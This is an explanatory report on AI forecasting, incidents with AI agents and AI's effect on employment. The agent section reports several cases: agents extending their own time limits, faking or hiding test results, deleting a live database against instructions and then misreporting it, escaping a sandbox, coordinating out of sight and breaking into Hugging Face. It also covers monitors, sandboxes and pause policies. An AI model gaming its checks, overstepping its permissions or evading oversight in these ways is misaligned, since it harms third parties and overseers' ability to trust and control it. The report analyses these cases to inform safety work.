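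The agreement among the other methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because nearly all of them start from METR's estimate or Anthropic's own data. Some of the data also cover a very short period. Claude led under 1% of Anthropic's research work in February 2026 and 26% in August. If the odds kept growing at that rate, the share would pass 90% by February 2027. That would be astonishing, which is a good reason to distrust extrapolations from this measure until Anthropic publishes another figure.

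The group has also changed its dates often. *AI 2027* described AI taking over AI research during 2027. By the start of 2026, Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder, a lower bar than a SAR, was late 2029. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, moved it to mid-2028, partly because METR's time horizons had grown faster and partly because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed Kokotajlo. It led him to lower the 80% horizon he thought an automated coder would need, from three years to one. With the four-month doubling time he then assumed, this change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

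Forecasters should change their forecasts when evidence arrives, and few other groups publish enough detail for anyone to criticise. But the group's scenario overestimated progress in 2025 and its simulation underestimated it in 2026, so an error of a year or more in either direction wouldn't be surprising. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and says he would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. His estimate seems easier to defend than "likely".

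### Christiano, Patel and the company leaders

Paul Christiano, who recently joined OpenAI's board, formerly led the company's work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. In an interview published on 16 November (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*), he said, speaking as a private citizen, that the chance of superintelligence within a year was "something like maybe" one in three. That is just below the AI Futures Project's range for TED-AI, but his estimate covers a slightly shorter period and a more demanding event, the arrival of AI that people would have very little chance of controlling.

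An OpenAI board member put the risk of an AI takeover in the next year closer to 10% than 1%, and significantly higher if companies continued at full speed. He wants them to pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their models and methods from theft. "I think they should stop that right now," he said, as quoted by Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*.

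Patel (2026) had spent a year and a half arguing that AI's inability to learn on the job made it much less useful than people assumed. Earlier in 2026, he would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, he explains that AI's results in mathematics changed his mind. AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without showing much ability to ask deep questions or found new fields. Mathematicians care about those abilities because they want to understand things, but AI companies mostly want whatever makes training work better, whether or not anyone understands why. A system that persistently tries combinations of known ideas would therefore be worth even more to AI companies than to mathematicians.

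Company leaders had already given early dates. Some expected AGI within one to four years, according to a review of the field by Sarma and colleagues at the start of 2026. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has forecast what he calls a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" for 2026 or 2027. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in 2026 that AGI might come within five years and needed one or two more breakthroughs. Elon Musk gave the end of 2026, a year after his previous deadline for AI smarter than any human. These leaders have the advantage of seeing unreleased models, but they also have to raise money.

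### The sceptics and their record

The best-known case for slow change is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton. They distinguish inventing AI methods from building useful products and adopting them, and argue that adoption takes decades because organisations have to rearrange their work and people want evidence of safety before they trust a machine with anything dangerous. Factories took about forty years to get the full benefit of electric motors because their owners first had to redesign the buildings. Someone with this view could accept that a SAR will arrive in 2027 and still expect ordinary life to change slowly.

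The economist Daron Acemoglu reached a similar conclusion by arithmetic in 2024. He estimated that AI could affect about a fifth of tasks and that automating about a quarter of those would be profitable within ten years, which comes to roughly 5% of all tasks. With modest cost savings on each task, AI would raise productivity by less than 1% over the decade. Nobody can check the forecast until 2034. Its weak point is the estimate that AI could affect a fifth of tasks, which he based on what AI could do in 2023.

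Narayanan and Kapoor have been right about benchmarks. In late 2025, they and several of the people behind *AI 2027* said in a joint statement that they expected most existing benchmarks to saturate soon, so high scores alone don't refute Narayanan and Kapoor's view. Their expectation of slow adoption looks weaker, because AI revenue has beaten most forecasts and Anthropic's engineers handed most of their coding to Claude in about 15 months. However, AI companies are unusually keen adopters, and Patel asked Christiano why revenue growth was slowing if AI progress had doubled.

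Yann LeCun objects on technical grounds, arguing that language models lack a proper model of the physical world, can't plan by imagining the results of their actions and need far more examples than people do, who learn to drive in about 20 hours. In 2022 he said that a model trained on text would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Chatbots were correctly answering questions about such situations within about a year.

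LeCun also argued that errors must accumulate. If a model has a 1% chance of going wrong at each step and can't recover, it will complete 100 steps 37% of the time (0.99^100) and 1,000 steps almost never. Yet the best models' time horizons have grown from seconds to more than 12 hours, largely because agents can notice and repair many of their mistakes. His doubts about the physical world have held up better, since robots still can't do most housework.

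Gary Marcus, who had dismissed Schmidt's forecast about mathematics, published an essay called *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* in 2022, shortly before some of the largest gains in the field's history. But he also predicted that agents would be unreliable outside narrow uses in 2025, and the AI Forecast Ledger lists Sam Altman's contrary prediction as a miss.

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who considers himself a moderate, argues in *Where I stand on RSI* (2026) that the competitive culture of the leading companies and of San Francisco amplifies every fear about AI. He also recalls that the main risks people warned of in 2023 and 2024 did not arrive when predicted. His argument is a good reason not to treat the worries of twenty employees as twenty independent pieces of evidence, but it has little bearing on whether METR's measurement is right.

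Ege Erdil, now at Google DeepMind, may be the hardest sceptic to dismiss, because he expects a great deal from AI. In a discussion with Kokotajlo, published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he predicted that by the end of 2027 AI would be able to beat any video game on Steam, a large online shop, and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. Such achievements would therefore count against LeCun and Marcus, but wouldn't show whether Erdil or Kokotajlo is right.

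### What 2027 could settle

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, consider it plausible that progress up to 2030 will slow, continue at its current pace or accelerate dramatically. The report's contributors included both Kapoor and Tom Davidson, who models intelligence explosions, so a narrower forecast would have been hard to agree on. Sarma and colleagues, in a review drafted mostly by language models under their direction, found that even people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions. Three disagreements explain much of the difference in forecast dates, and evidence from 2027 could help resolve each.

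One question is whether skill on measurable tasks carries over to tasks with unclear goals. Cindy Wu, a critic of an essay by Patel, argued that most of the work of building AGI is turning a vague goal into a measure that AI can't cheat. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, replies that good measures already exist, such as how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen or how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game. He adds that methods invented for one purpose often turn out to be general, such as the transformer, which researchers designed for translation but which also generates images.

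Wu's point about general methods is strong. His first example is weaker than he thinks, because OpenAI got large gains between GPT-4o and o3 from training after pretraining, and a measure of how well a model predicts text would not have captured those gains. In November 2026, no model met Epoch AI's employee standard on its research tasks. If benchmark scores keep climbing in 2027 and models still don't meet that standard, Wu is probably right.

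Erdil and Kokotajlo differ mainly over compute. Both accept that AI speeds up research, but Erdil doubts that better software on a fixed stock of chips can sustain the process through many successive improvements. Kokotajlo thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI will fully automate AI research in 2027, and that progress will then probably accelerate a lot. The most informative evidence would be a second measurement like METR's, together with figures for the compute the company uses for experiments. If AI takes over much more of the research in 2027 while experiment compute grows at its usual rate, and progress stays at about twice its old pace, compute is probably the limit. If progress instead reaches three or four times its old pace, Erdil's estimate of 10–20% will look too low.

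The last disagreement is about how much outsiders should revise their forecasts because of evidence they can't see. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, the public version of METR's assessment omits the specific evidence that training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. invertedpassion (2026), in *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement*, adds that Anthropic is about to sell shares to the public and benefits from appearing to accelerate. That is a fair warning, but Anthropic's public report in August gave a lower speed-up than METR thought accurate, which a company trying to exaggerate would be unlikely to do. Mowshowitz makes nearly the opposite criticism, as he thinks the companies had already published enough for people to revise their forecasts months earlier.

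It seems reasonable for outsiders to accept METR's estimate with its full range, from 1.3 to 3, and not to move their forecasts even earlier because of what the redacted pages might contain. They will also be able to check part of the estimate. By late 2027 Anthropic will probably have released models at least as strong as the internal ones METR studied, and anyone can run those on public benchmarks. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic's version of the capabilities index was rising by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and by about 29 afterwards. If the growth of Claude's scores on Epoch AI's public index has also roughly doubled since then, the redactions will matter much less.

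## What has gone wrong when AI ran code, and what limits are in place?

AI agents running code they wrote have extended their own time limits, deleted a company's live database and, in July 2026, broken into another company's servers during a test. The harm has been modest so far, and companies have useful tools for preventing more, including closed test environments and monitors that track what agents do. But in the most serious case, OpenAI had not switched its monitors on. Companies have also set thresholds for how much AI may speed up AI research before they treat the speedup as a warning, and in November 2026 Anthropic said it had reached its threshold.

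### What changes when nobody reads the code first

When an agent runs its own code, a mistake can take effect before anyone has read the code, which worried Hinton in 2023. Agents also work fast. In the July break-in, they gained near-total control of several groups of the other company's servers about a day after running their first command there.

Agents can go wrong in three ways. An agent makes a mistake when it tries to do what the person wanted and fails. It reward hacks when it gets a high score without doing the task as intended. It pursues an unwanted goal when it works towards something nobody asked for, even if doing so no longer helps with its task. Backups undo many mistakes, but they don't help much against an agent that has learned to fool its test, because nobody knows there is anything to undo.

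### A longer time limit and a faked test

In August 2024, the Tokyo company Sakana AI reported one of the earliest cases. It had set a time limit for each experiment run by the first version of the AI Scientist, its paper-writing system. When some experiments ran over, the system edited its own script to extend the limit instead of making the code faster. This was a mild form of reward hacking, possible only because Sakana had put the limit in a file the system could edit.

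The same system also made ordinary mistakes. One of its scripts kept launching new copies of itself until a researcher stepped in, and another saved its progress so often that it filled nearly a terabyte of storage. Sakana lost some computing time. It recommended running such systems in a sandbox, a closed computing environment that limits what code can reach.

In a more worrying case from 2025, some versions of the Darwin Gödel Machine, the coding agent that rewrites its own scaffold, claimed to have tested their code when they had not. They wrote text that looked like the testing tool's report of a pass, then continued as if the report were real. This was probably a mistake, since language models often produce plausible but unfounded text.

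The researchers then asked the system to fix the problem and scored each new version with a program that looked for faked reports. One version was still faking reports but got a perfect score by removing the markers that the program relied on, which the instructions forbade. The researchers caught this reward hacking because they kept a record of every change.

### A database deleted during a freeze

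In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with an agent from the company Replit. He had told the agent to make no more changes without his permission, but it ran a command that deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and almost as many companies. The agent then wrongly told him he could not restore the data, but he got the records back.

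The agent also wrote that it had "panicked". This is weak evidence about the cause, because a model asked to explain an error will produce an explanation whether or not it is true. The agent most likely deleted the data by mistake, since doing so served no goal that anyone has identified.

Lemkin's freeze was only a written instruction to the model, and nothing in the software enforced it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones. This protects data much better than a more strongly worded instruction would, because an agent without access to the live database can't delete it, even if it misreads a request.

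### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent must exploit a flaw in a program and retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. To measure their full ability, OpenAI ran them with fewer safeguards than its public products have.

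The agents exploited flaws in a service inside the test environment, which let them leave messages for one another and reach the internet. While looking for the answers, they inferred that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, might have them, and they broke into its systems between 10 and 13 July. They ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained a limited amount of private data.

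Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. It also told law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI's security alarm went off on 19 July, when agents were also taking control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI linked the activity to the Hugging Face intrusion the next day.

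OpenAI had missed earlier signs. An agent left the first message on 12 May, and later that month one team noticed the messages and the forbidden internet access. But the managers who dealt with an outage in early July didn't know how much the agents were communicating. Their repairs happened to erase the messages, but testing resumed, and by 8 July the agents had set up a new message board.

Reward hacking was a main cause of the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. The agents rarely gave up, even on tasks that may have had no solution. Most of the agents had already found the right answer by cheating, but they kept going because they had read online that the test also checked how an agent got its answer. OpenAI's version didn't check this, so breaking into Hugging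 Face had no effect on their scores.

In its first statement, in July, OpenAI (2026) described the models as "hyperfocused" on solving the test. But the fuller account in August showed that some agents had stopped working on their own tasks and were collecting passwords and access that might be useful to the group. Of these cases, this comes closest to an AI pursuing an unwanted goal. The goal seems to have developed from the test and the messages, and there is no sign that the models had a settled aim of their own beforehand.

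The agents behaved very differently. One paused after noting in its reasoning that attacking Hugging Face's real systems would be unauthorised, but went ahead after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Others read the messages and refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. A safety test with only a handful of runs could easily have recorded only the refusals.

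*AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports other escapes, in which agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic got out of supposedly secure internal environments and hacked into companies. In August, Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* described agents taking unauthorised actions online during a British safety evaluation. In October, agents in an outside company's evaluation probed Epoch AI's website for weaknesses three times, according to an incident notice in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. All these incidents happened during testing or other internal use, where companies push models hardest and often relax the safeguards.

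### How often agents cheat

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found cheating in every one of its tests of what models can do, according to its report *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*. In its cybersecurity tests, all five models it examined, from OpenAI and Anthropic, tried to get around the rules, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

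The best comparison between companies came in December 2026 from Gray Swan, an AI security startup. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, with results for 20 models. The test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times (Faisal, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, 2026). InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) lists several of the cheating rates.

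| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Google's models cheat at rates ranging from 8% to 63%, so cheating isn't a fixed property of language models, and developers can evidently reduce it a great deal. OpenAI's low rates may be partly due to what happened in July. By late August, the company was expanding training that rewards models for reporting a broken task or stopping safely, though nobody has shown that this explains the low rates.

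Even a low rate of cheating adds up over many tasks. If an agent cheated independently in 0.8% of tasks, the chance of at least one case in 100 tasks would be 55%. At 4.1%, the chance would be 98%. Many real tasks offer no tempting shortcut, which would make these figures too high. But they could be too low if models behave better when they recognise a test, a possibility that Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations.

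Gray Swan defines cheating fairly broadly, to include tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a self-defeating way, and crossing a boundary. In one run, an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it. This could have been a careless mistake, much like Replit's, but knowing whether it was would not help the user.

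These rates also matter because cheating is linked to unwanted goals. InternetUA mentions research that Anthropic published in August, in which models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved more seriously. If that holds generally, a developer that tolerates small hacks because they do no harm is taking a larger risk than it appears.

### Sandboxes, permissions and approval

A sandbox gives the agent its own virtual computer, so a bad command damages only that computer. This works if nothing connects the sandbox to the outside, but a programming agent usually needs to install software, which requires a connection. At OpenAI, the agents got out through the service that provided this connection. OpenAI has since built more isolated sandboxes and added controls to keep one breach from exposing the rest of its network.

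Restricted permissions limit what an agent can do even when it behaves badly. An agent that only has to answer questions about a database needs permission to read it, not to delete it. Restricting permissions takes very little effort and would have prevented the Replit deletion, though it doesn't help when the task itself requires dangerous permissions.

Requiring human approval addresses Hinton's worry most directly, because a person reads each action before it takes effect. An Anthropic study of millions of agent actions found that a person appeared to be involved in about 73% of them and that only 0.8% appeared irreversible, according to Latent Space. But people tire of approving each action. Anthropic found that new Claude Code users let it run without approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40%, though they also interrupted it more often.

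The experienced users have a point. If an agent takes 300 actions a day and each takes 20 seconds to read, checking them all takes 100 minutes, or almost 17 hours for ten agents. Approval can only work at that scale if people review a small selection of the actions, such as the irreversible ones, and something else checks the rest.

Companies therefore use AI to review AI. Some reviewers read an agent's actions afterwards and can raise an alarm, while others check actions before they happen and can block them. Anthropic's risk report describes both kinds. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that its systems blocked about one agent action in 47,000. At that rate, an agent that acts every ten seconds would be blocked about once in 130 hours of work, and a thousand such agents would together be blocked about once every eight minutes.

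The figure suggests that automatic blocking rarely interrupts work. It doesn't measure how many harmful actions the system let through, so on its own it is weak evidence of safety. If the rate fell to one in 100,000, the agents might have improved, or the reviewer might be missing more harmful actions.

OpenAI found that a model's tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than 100-fold under the instructions and software that ChatGPT uses. It also estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. Both results are encouraging, but OpenAI had improved its monitors with that incident in mind, so a different kind of misbehaviour would be a fairer test of them. OpenAI now requires monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in tests or in reinforcement learning. For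 the most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

In its risk report, Anthropic considers it "likely" that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe caused by faults it knows about. It considers this only "somewhat likely" for a hidden fault that affected a model's behaviour everywhere, though it also thinks such a fault is very unlikely to exist.

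### Thresholds for AI-accelerated research

Sandboxes and monitors deal with individual actions. Companies also have policies for the larger risk that AI will speed up AI research until people can no longer keep track of it.

According to Cotra's summary, Anthropic's threshold has two conditions. The company must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to the research, and AI must plausibly be the cause, rather than faster growth in compute or other inputs. The highest level in OpenAI's policy, as published in April 2025, is much harder to reach. A model must either be a superhuman research scientist or, for several months, cut the time a generation of progress takes to a fifth of what it was in 2024.

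Anthropic's August risk report put the company below this threshold, while METR thought it plausible that the July models had already crossed it. METR still agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from those models was low. The threshold is an early warning, so crossing it does not necessarily mean there is immediate danger.

METR had been more critical of the previous report, published in February. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that the risk was very low. The claim could still be true, but readers of a safety report have to judge it mostly by the argument given.

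Anthropic changed its position within days in November. It first said in its share sale documents that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR published its findings on 5 November, and Cotra, who works there but took no part in the assessment, concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

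Companies can face legal claims over false statements in such a filing, which makes this more credible than a blog post. They also have a reason to list every risk they can think of, so the admission may be overly cautious. The word "expect" in the definition allowed the warning to be issued before the doubling was certain, which is sensible for a warning but makes the decision hard for outsiders to check.

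The second condition is still open to dispute. Tadepalli argues that extra compute for experiments explains more than half of Anthropic's acceleration. If that is correct, it would count against the condition, but it would be little reason for relief because the models would be improving just as fast.

### What the law requires

No US law limits how fast a company may automate its research. President Trump's administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves on safety, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). The administration has also drawn up a framework for evaluating the most capable models, but Hiscott and colleagues report that it decided not to publish it.

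California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, goes further than the other measures that bear on these cases. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, which makes some voluntary promises legally binding. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days and regularly send it summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is small for these companies.

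The law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. Kaplan disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than that, which suggests that many of the most capable models now fall outside the definition. The law also covers loss of control mainly where someone dies or is injured. Nobody was hurt in the Hugging Face break-in, so it is unclear whether the law would cover an identical incident.

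The European Union's AI Act has a lower threshold, 10^25 operations, above which it presumes that a model poses systemic risk. Developers of such models must assess and reduce the risk and report serious incidents. But these duties apply to models that a company puts on the European market, and the model that drove the July break-in was for internal research only.

Older laws also fit awkwardly. American computer-crime law generally requires someone to have intended the unauthorised access, and Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he strongly believed there was "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part. The Record expected the case to raise questions about liability. A civil negligence claim seems more suitable than a prosecution.

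### The argument over slowing down

In June 2026, Anthropic proposed that the world should have a way to pause AI development and verify that everyone had stopped (Stan, 2026, *Claude writes 80% of its code, calls for AI pause*). On 12 September, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". He cited the break-in at Hugging Face and the start of recursive self-improvement across the industry (*Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개*, 2026). The same article mentions a statement in which 1,386 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of automated AI research.

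Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a possible law that would require companies to assess risks, submit to tests and audits, and give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. The law would also set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement and to govern the pace of the most advanced models generally. He wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its controls on exports to China.

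He rejects a complete stop as "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and that its benefits for medicine and science are large, and he believes companies can build it safely. Opponents of any slowdown can use the first two reasons against his own plan. A company that slows down alone loses ground to rivals that don't, and OpenAI expects other models, including open-source ones, to match the abilities of its July agents soon.

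In its September account of automated research, OpenAI made a different case for continuing. It argued that an automated researcher could also work on alignment and on defences against dangerous agents, so slowing AI research might slow safety work too. It added that this doesn't make rapid self-improvement desirable in itself, and that going ahead must depend on keeping human control. The argument is reasonable, but it assumes that safety research speeds up as much as other AI research. AI has sped up research most on tasks that a computer can score, and it is very hard to score whether a model has a hidden aim.

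Other critics think Amodei asks for too little. Mowshowitz points out that governments could stop the companies or the companies could choose to stop, and wants Congress to obtain METR's unredacted report. Amodei's position is also awkward because, as Chan and Huamani noted, METR found that Anthropic had doubled its pace over the year in which he called for everyone to slow down. That could be hypocrisy, or what he would expect of a company that won't slow down unless its competitors do.

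Short pauses are feasible, because companies have already made them. After the break-in, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on the models it was preparing for release, and in late August its largest planned run was still on hold. Anthropic's six-week delay in November was also voluntary. GPT-6 Astra still came out that autumn, though, and neither company has committed to a pause long enough for a competitor to overtake it.

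## Has AI cost people jobs so far?

AI has not yet caused job losses large enough to show in total employment in the United States or Denmark, the two countries with the most detailed evidence. AI may well have made it harder for young Americans to get a first job in occupations where it can do much of the work. Companies have hired fewer young people in those occupations since 2022, but nobody has shown how much of that decline is due to AI.

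For AI to reduce employment, people have to use it, it has to increase their output, and employers have to respond by employing fewer of them. There is very good evidence that people use AI at work, but the evidence that it increases their output is mixed, and the evidence that employers need fewer people as a result is even weaker.

### Do programmers produce more with AI?

In a trial METR ran in early 2025, AI slowed experienced programmers down while they believed it was speeding them up. The 16 programmers listed 246 real tasks from open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. They took 19% longer with AI, although they had expected it to cut their time by 24%.

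METR tried to repeat the trial with newer tools and published the results in February 2026. Developers from the first trial now took about 18% less time with AI, and new recruits about 4% less, though the range of uncertainty for both estimates included a small slowdown. METR thought the true gains were probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part and others held back the tasks they most wanted AI for, so the trial lost many of the people and tasks that AI helps most. It was also hard to measure how long a task took when a developer had several agents working at once.

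Studies inside companies find larger effects, but they measure activity. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered its staff to double their output with AI. The number of pull requests (proposed code changes) per developer doubled, and the share that the firm later reversed did not rise, which is some evidence that quality held up. However, developers told to double their output can split the same work into more pull requests, and some of the changes that the firm kept may not have been needed.

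The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match, MIT Sloan reported in September 2026. With a 180% rise, each release took more than twice as much coding activity as before (2.8 ÷ 1.3 ≈ 2.2). This supports Anthropic's warning against treating its own eightfold rise in code as a rise in productivity.

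When AI raises programmers' output, employment can fall or rise depending on how much demand for software grows. Suppose AI lets each programmer produce 30% more. A company that needs the same amount of software as before now needs only 77% of its programmers. If cheaper software leads customers to want 30% more of it, the company needs all its programmers, and if they want 50% more, it has to hire. Only employment data can show which of these has happened.

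### How researchers measure exposure

Few datasets record which workers use AI, so most studies compare occupations by their exposure, the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or speed up. The most widely used scores come from Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *GPTs are GPTs*. They took the task lists in O*NET, an American government database of occupations, and had people and GPT-4 rate each task. A task counts fully if a language model alone could halve the time it takes without loss of quality, and counts half if the model would need extra software to do so:

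exposure = (tasks a model can speed up alone + ½ × tasks that need extra software) ÷ all tasks

Suppose a model could speed up 8 of a hypothetical occupation's 20 tasks on its own and another 6 with extra software. Tasks that need the extra software count half, so the occupation's exposure is (8 + 3) ÷ 20, or 55%.

A high score doesn't mean that AI will replace the worker. An accountant who does the same work in half the time might lose her job, take on more clients or work fewer hours. The scores also describe what AI could do, which may be very different from what people use it for.

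The Anthropic Economic Index partly addresses this problem by counting how often people ask Claude for help with each kind of task. It also separates requests where Claude does the task from those where the user works through it with Claude. But it covers only one company's users, who may not be typical.

### Fewer young people in exposed jobs

The most discussed evidence that AI has affected employment comes from the payroll company ADP. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) followed a fixed set of American firms that employed between 3.5 and 5 million people each month from January 2021 to June 2026. It sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to AI and compared workers of different ages.

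Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 11% between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026. In the other three groups it grew by about 10%. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other three groups. The gap had been 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers in the same occupations show no comparable gap.

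Firms opened this gap by hiring fewer young people. Since 2022 young workers have become less likely to leave or lose their jobs, and the drop was at least as large in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed. The gap is largest in occupations where people use Claude to do tasks for them. Where people mostly work with Claude, employment has been flat or rising, particularly for older workers. Young workers may be more affected because AI is good at what people learn from textbooks, which is most of what new graduates have to offer, and worse at what people learn from years of practice.

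The 19% is the gap between young people's employment in exposed occupations and in other ones, not the share of their jobs that have disappeared. If 100 young people work in exposed occupations and 100 in other ones, and ten new graduates who would have become programmers become nurses instead, the totals change to 90 and 110. The exposed group is then 18% behind, yet nobody is out of work. Such shifts probably account for part of the real gap, since total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds at these firms fell by only about 2%. But employment at the firms as a whole rose by 6% over the same period, so young people did fare worse than the workforce overall.

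### Interest rates, over-hiring and remote work

Several other things changed at about the same time as AI arrived. The US Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release, and companies tend to postpone hiring when borrowing becomes more expensive. Technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic and then stopped. Firms that had learned to manage people remotely could also send junior work abroad. Any of these changes would hurt young people most, because they are more likely to be looking for a job and so depend on companies hiring.

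Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested these explanations by comparing the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI with the least exposed fifth, allowing for other differences between them. The figures below are for workers aged 22 to 25 at firms with records going back to 2018.

| Difference between occupations allowed for | Gap in employment growth by June 2026 |
|---|---|
| None | 17.9 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 points |
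| Whether people can do the job from home | 17.3 points |
| Share of job adverts offering remote work | 15.2 points |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9.1 points |
| Interest rates, remote job adverts and degrees together | 8.0 points |

Interest rates hardly matter in this comparison. However, the measure of sensitivity to them is based on rate changes before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods, so it may miss how the 2022 increases affected office work. Over-hiring by technology companies doesn't explain the gap either, since the gap is almost as large without those companies and essentially the same without computer occupations. The role of remote work is more contested. In *The Broken Ladder*, the economists Lambert and Schindler (2026) used online professional profiles and job adverts and found that remote work accounts for much of the apparent effect of AI.

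Adjusting for education makes the most difference. None of the least exposed occupations has more than 35% graduates, so comparing exposed and unexposed jobs largely means comparing graduates with everyone else. Allowing for education halves the gap, and with all three adjustments it is no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. If something other than AI has hurt young graduates, such as the disruption of their studies during the pandemic, the smaller figures are better. But AI could be affecting graduates in particular, because the knowledge it reproduces best is the kind that universities teach. In that case, adjusting for education would remove part of the effect the researchers wanted to measure. A similar gap appears in occupations with few graduates, which suggests that education doesn't explain all of it.

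Exposed occupations had also begun losing ground before ChatGPT. They did unusually well early in the pandemic, and their relative position for young workers has fallen by about 30 points since mid-2020. Roughly 13 of those points reversed the pandemic boom, which had disappeared by November 2022. The other 17 came afterwards and took exposed occupations well below their 2018 and 2019 levels, so the later fall was more than a return to normal.

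ADP's clients are not typical of the country, though, because they are larger than average and more of their staff work in exposed occupations. In the American Community Survey, a large government survey, the gap between 2022 and 2024 was only 2.2 points, compared with 13.2 in the payroll data. The two sources agree closely on professional, information and financial services but differ on education, health and public administration, where the survey found young people's employment growing faster in the most exposed jobs. A change in how the Census Bureau weights its survey explains some of the difference, but not most of it.

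Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) write in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* that they "cannot yet answer" definitively whether AI is causing the changes. That seems right. Young people are probably finding it harder to enter occupations exposed to AI, particularly in office work, and AI is probably one of the reasons, but its contribution could be small or large.

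The timing is evidence against AI being the main cause of the gap. Four-fifths of the gap had opened by July 2025, and in the months before that, AI was still slowing down the experienced programmers in METR's study. This evidence isn't decisive, since junior work is easier to automate than theirs, and managers may have stopped hiring because they expected AI to improve. But it does suggest that the gap's growth since mid-2025, while agents have improved so much, is better evidence about AI's effect than the gap's total size.

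### What the Danish records show

In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) separate Danish firms that use AI from those that don't, which comparing occupations can't do. They surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 occupations exposed to AI, including software development, customer support and journalism, and matched the answers to monthly government records of pay, hours and jobs.

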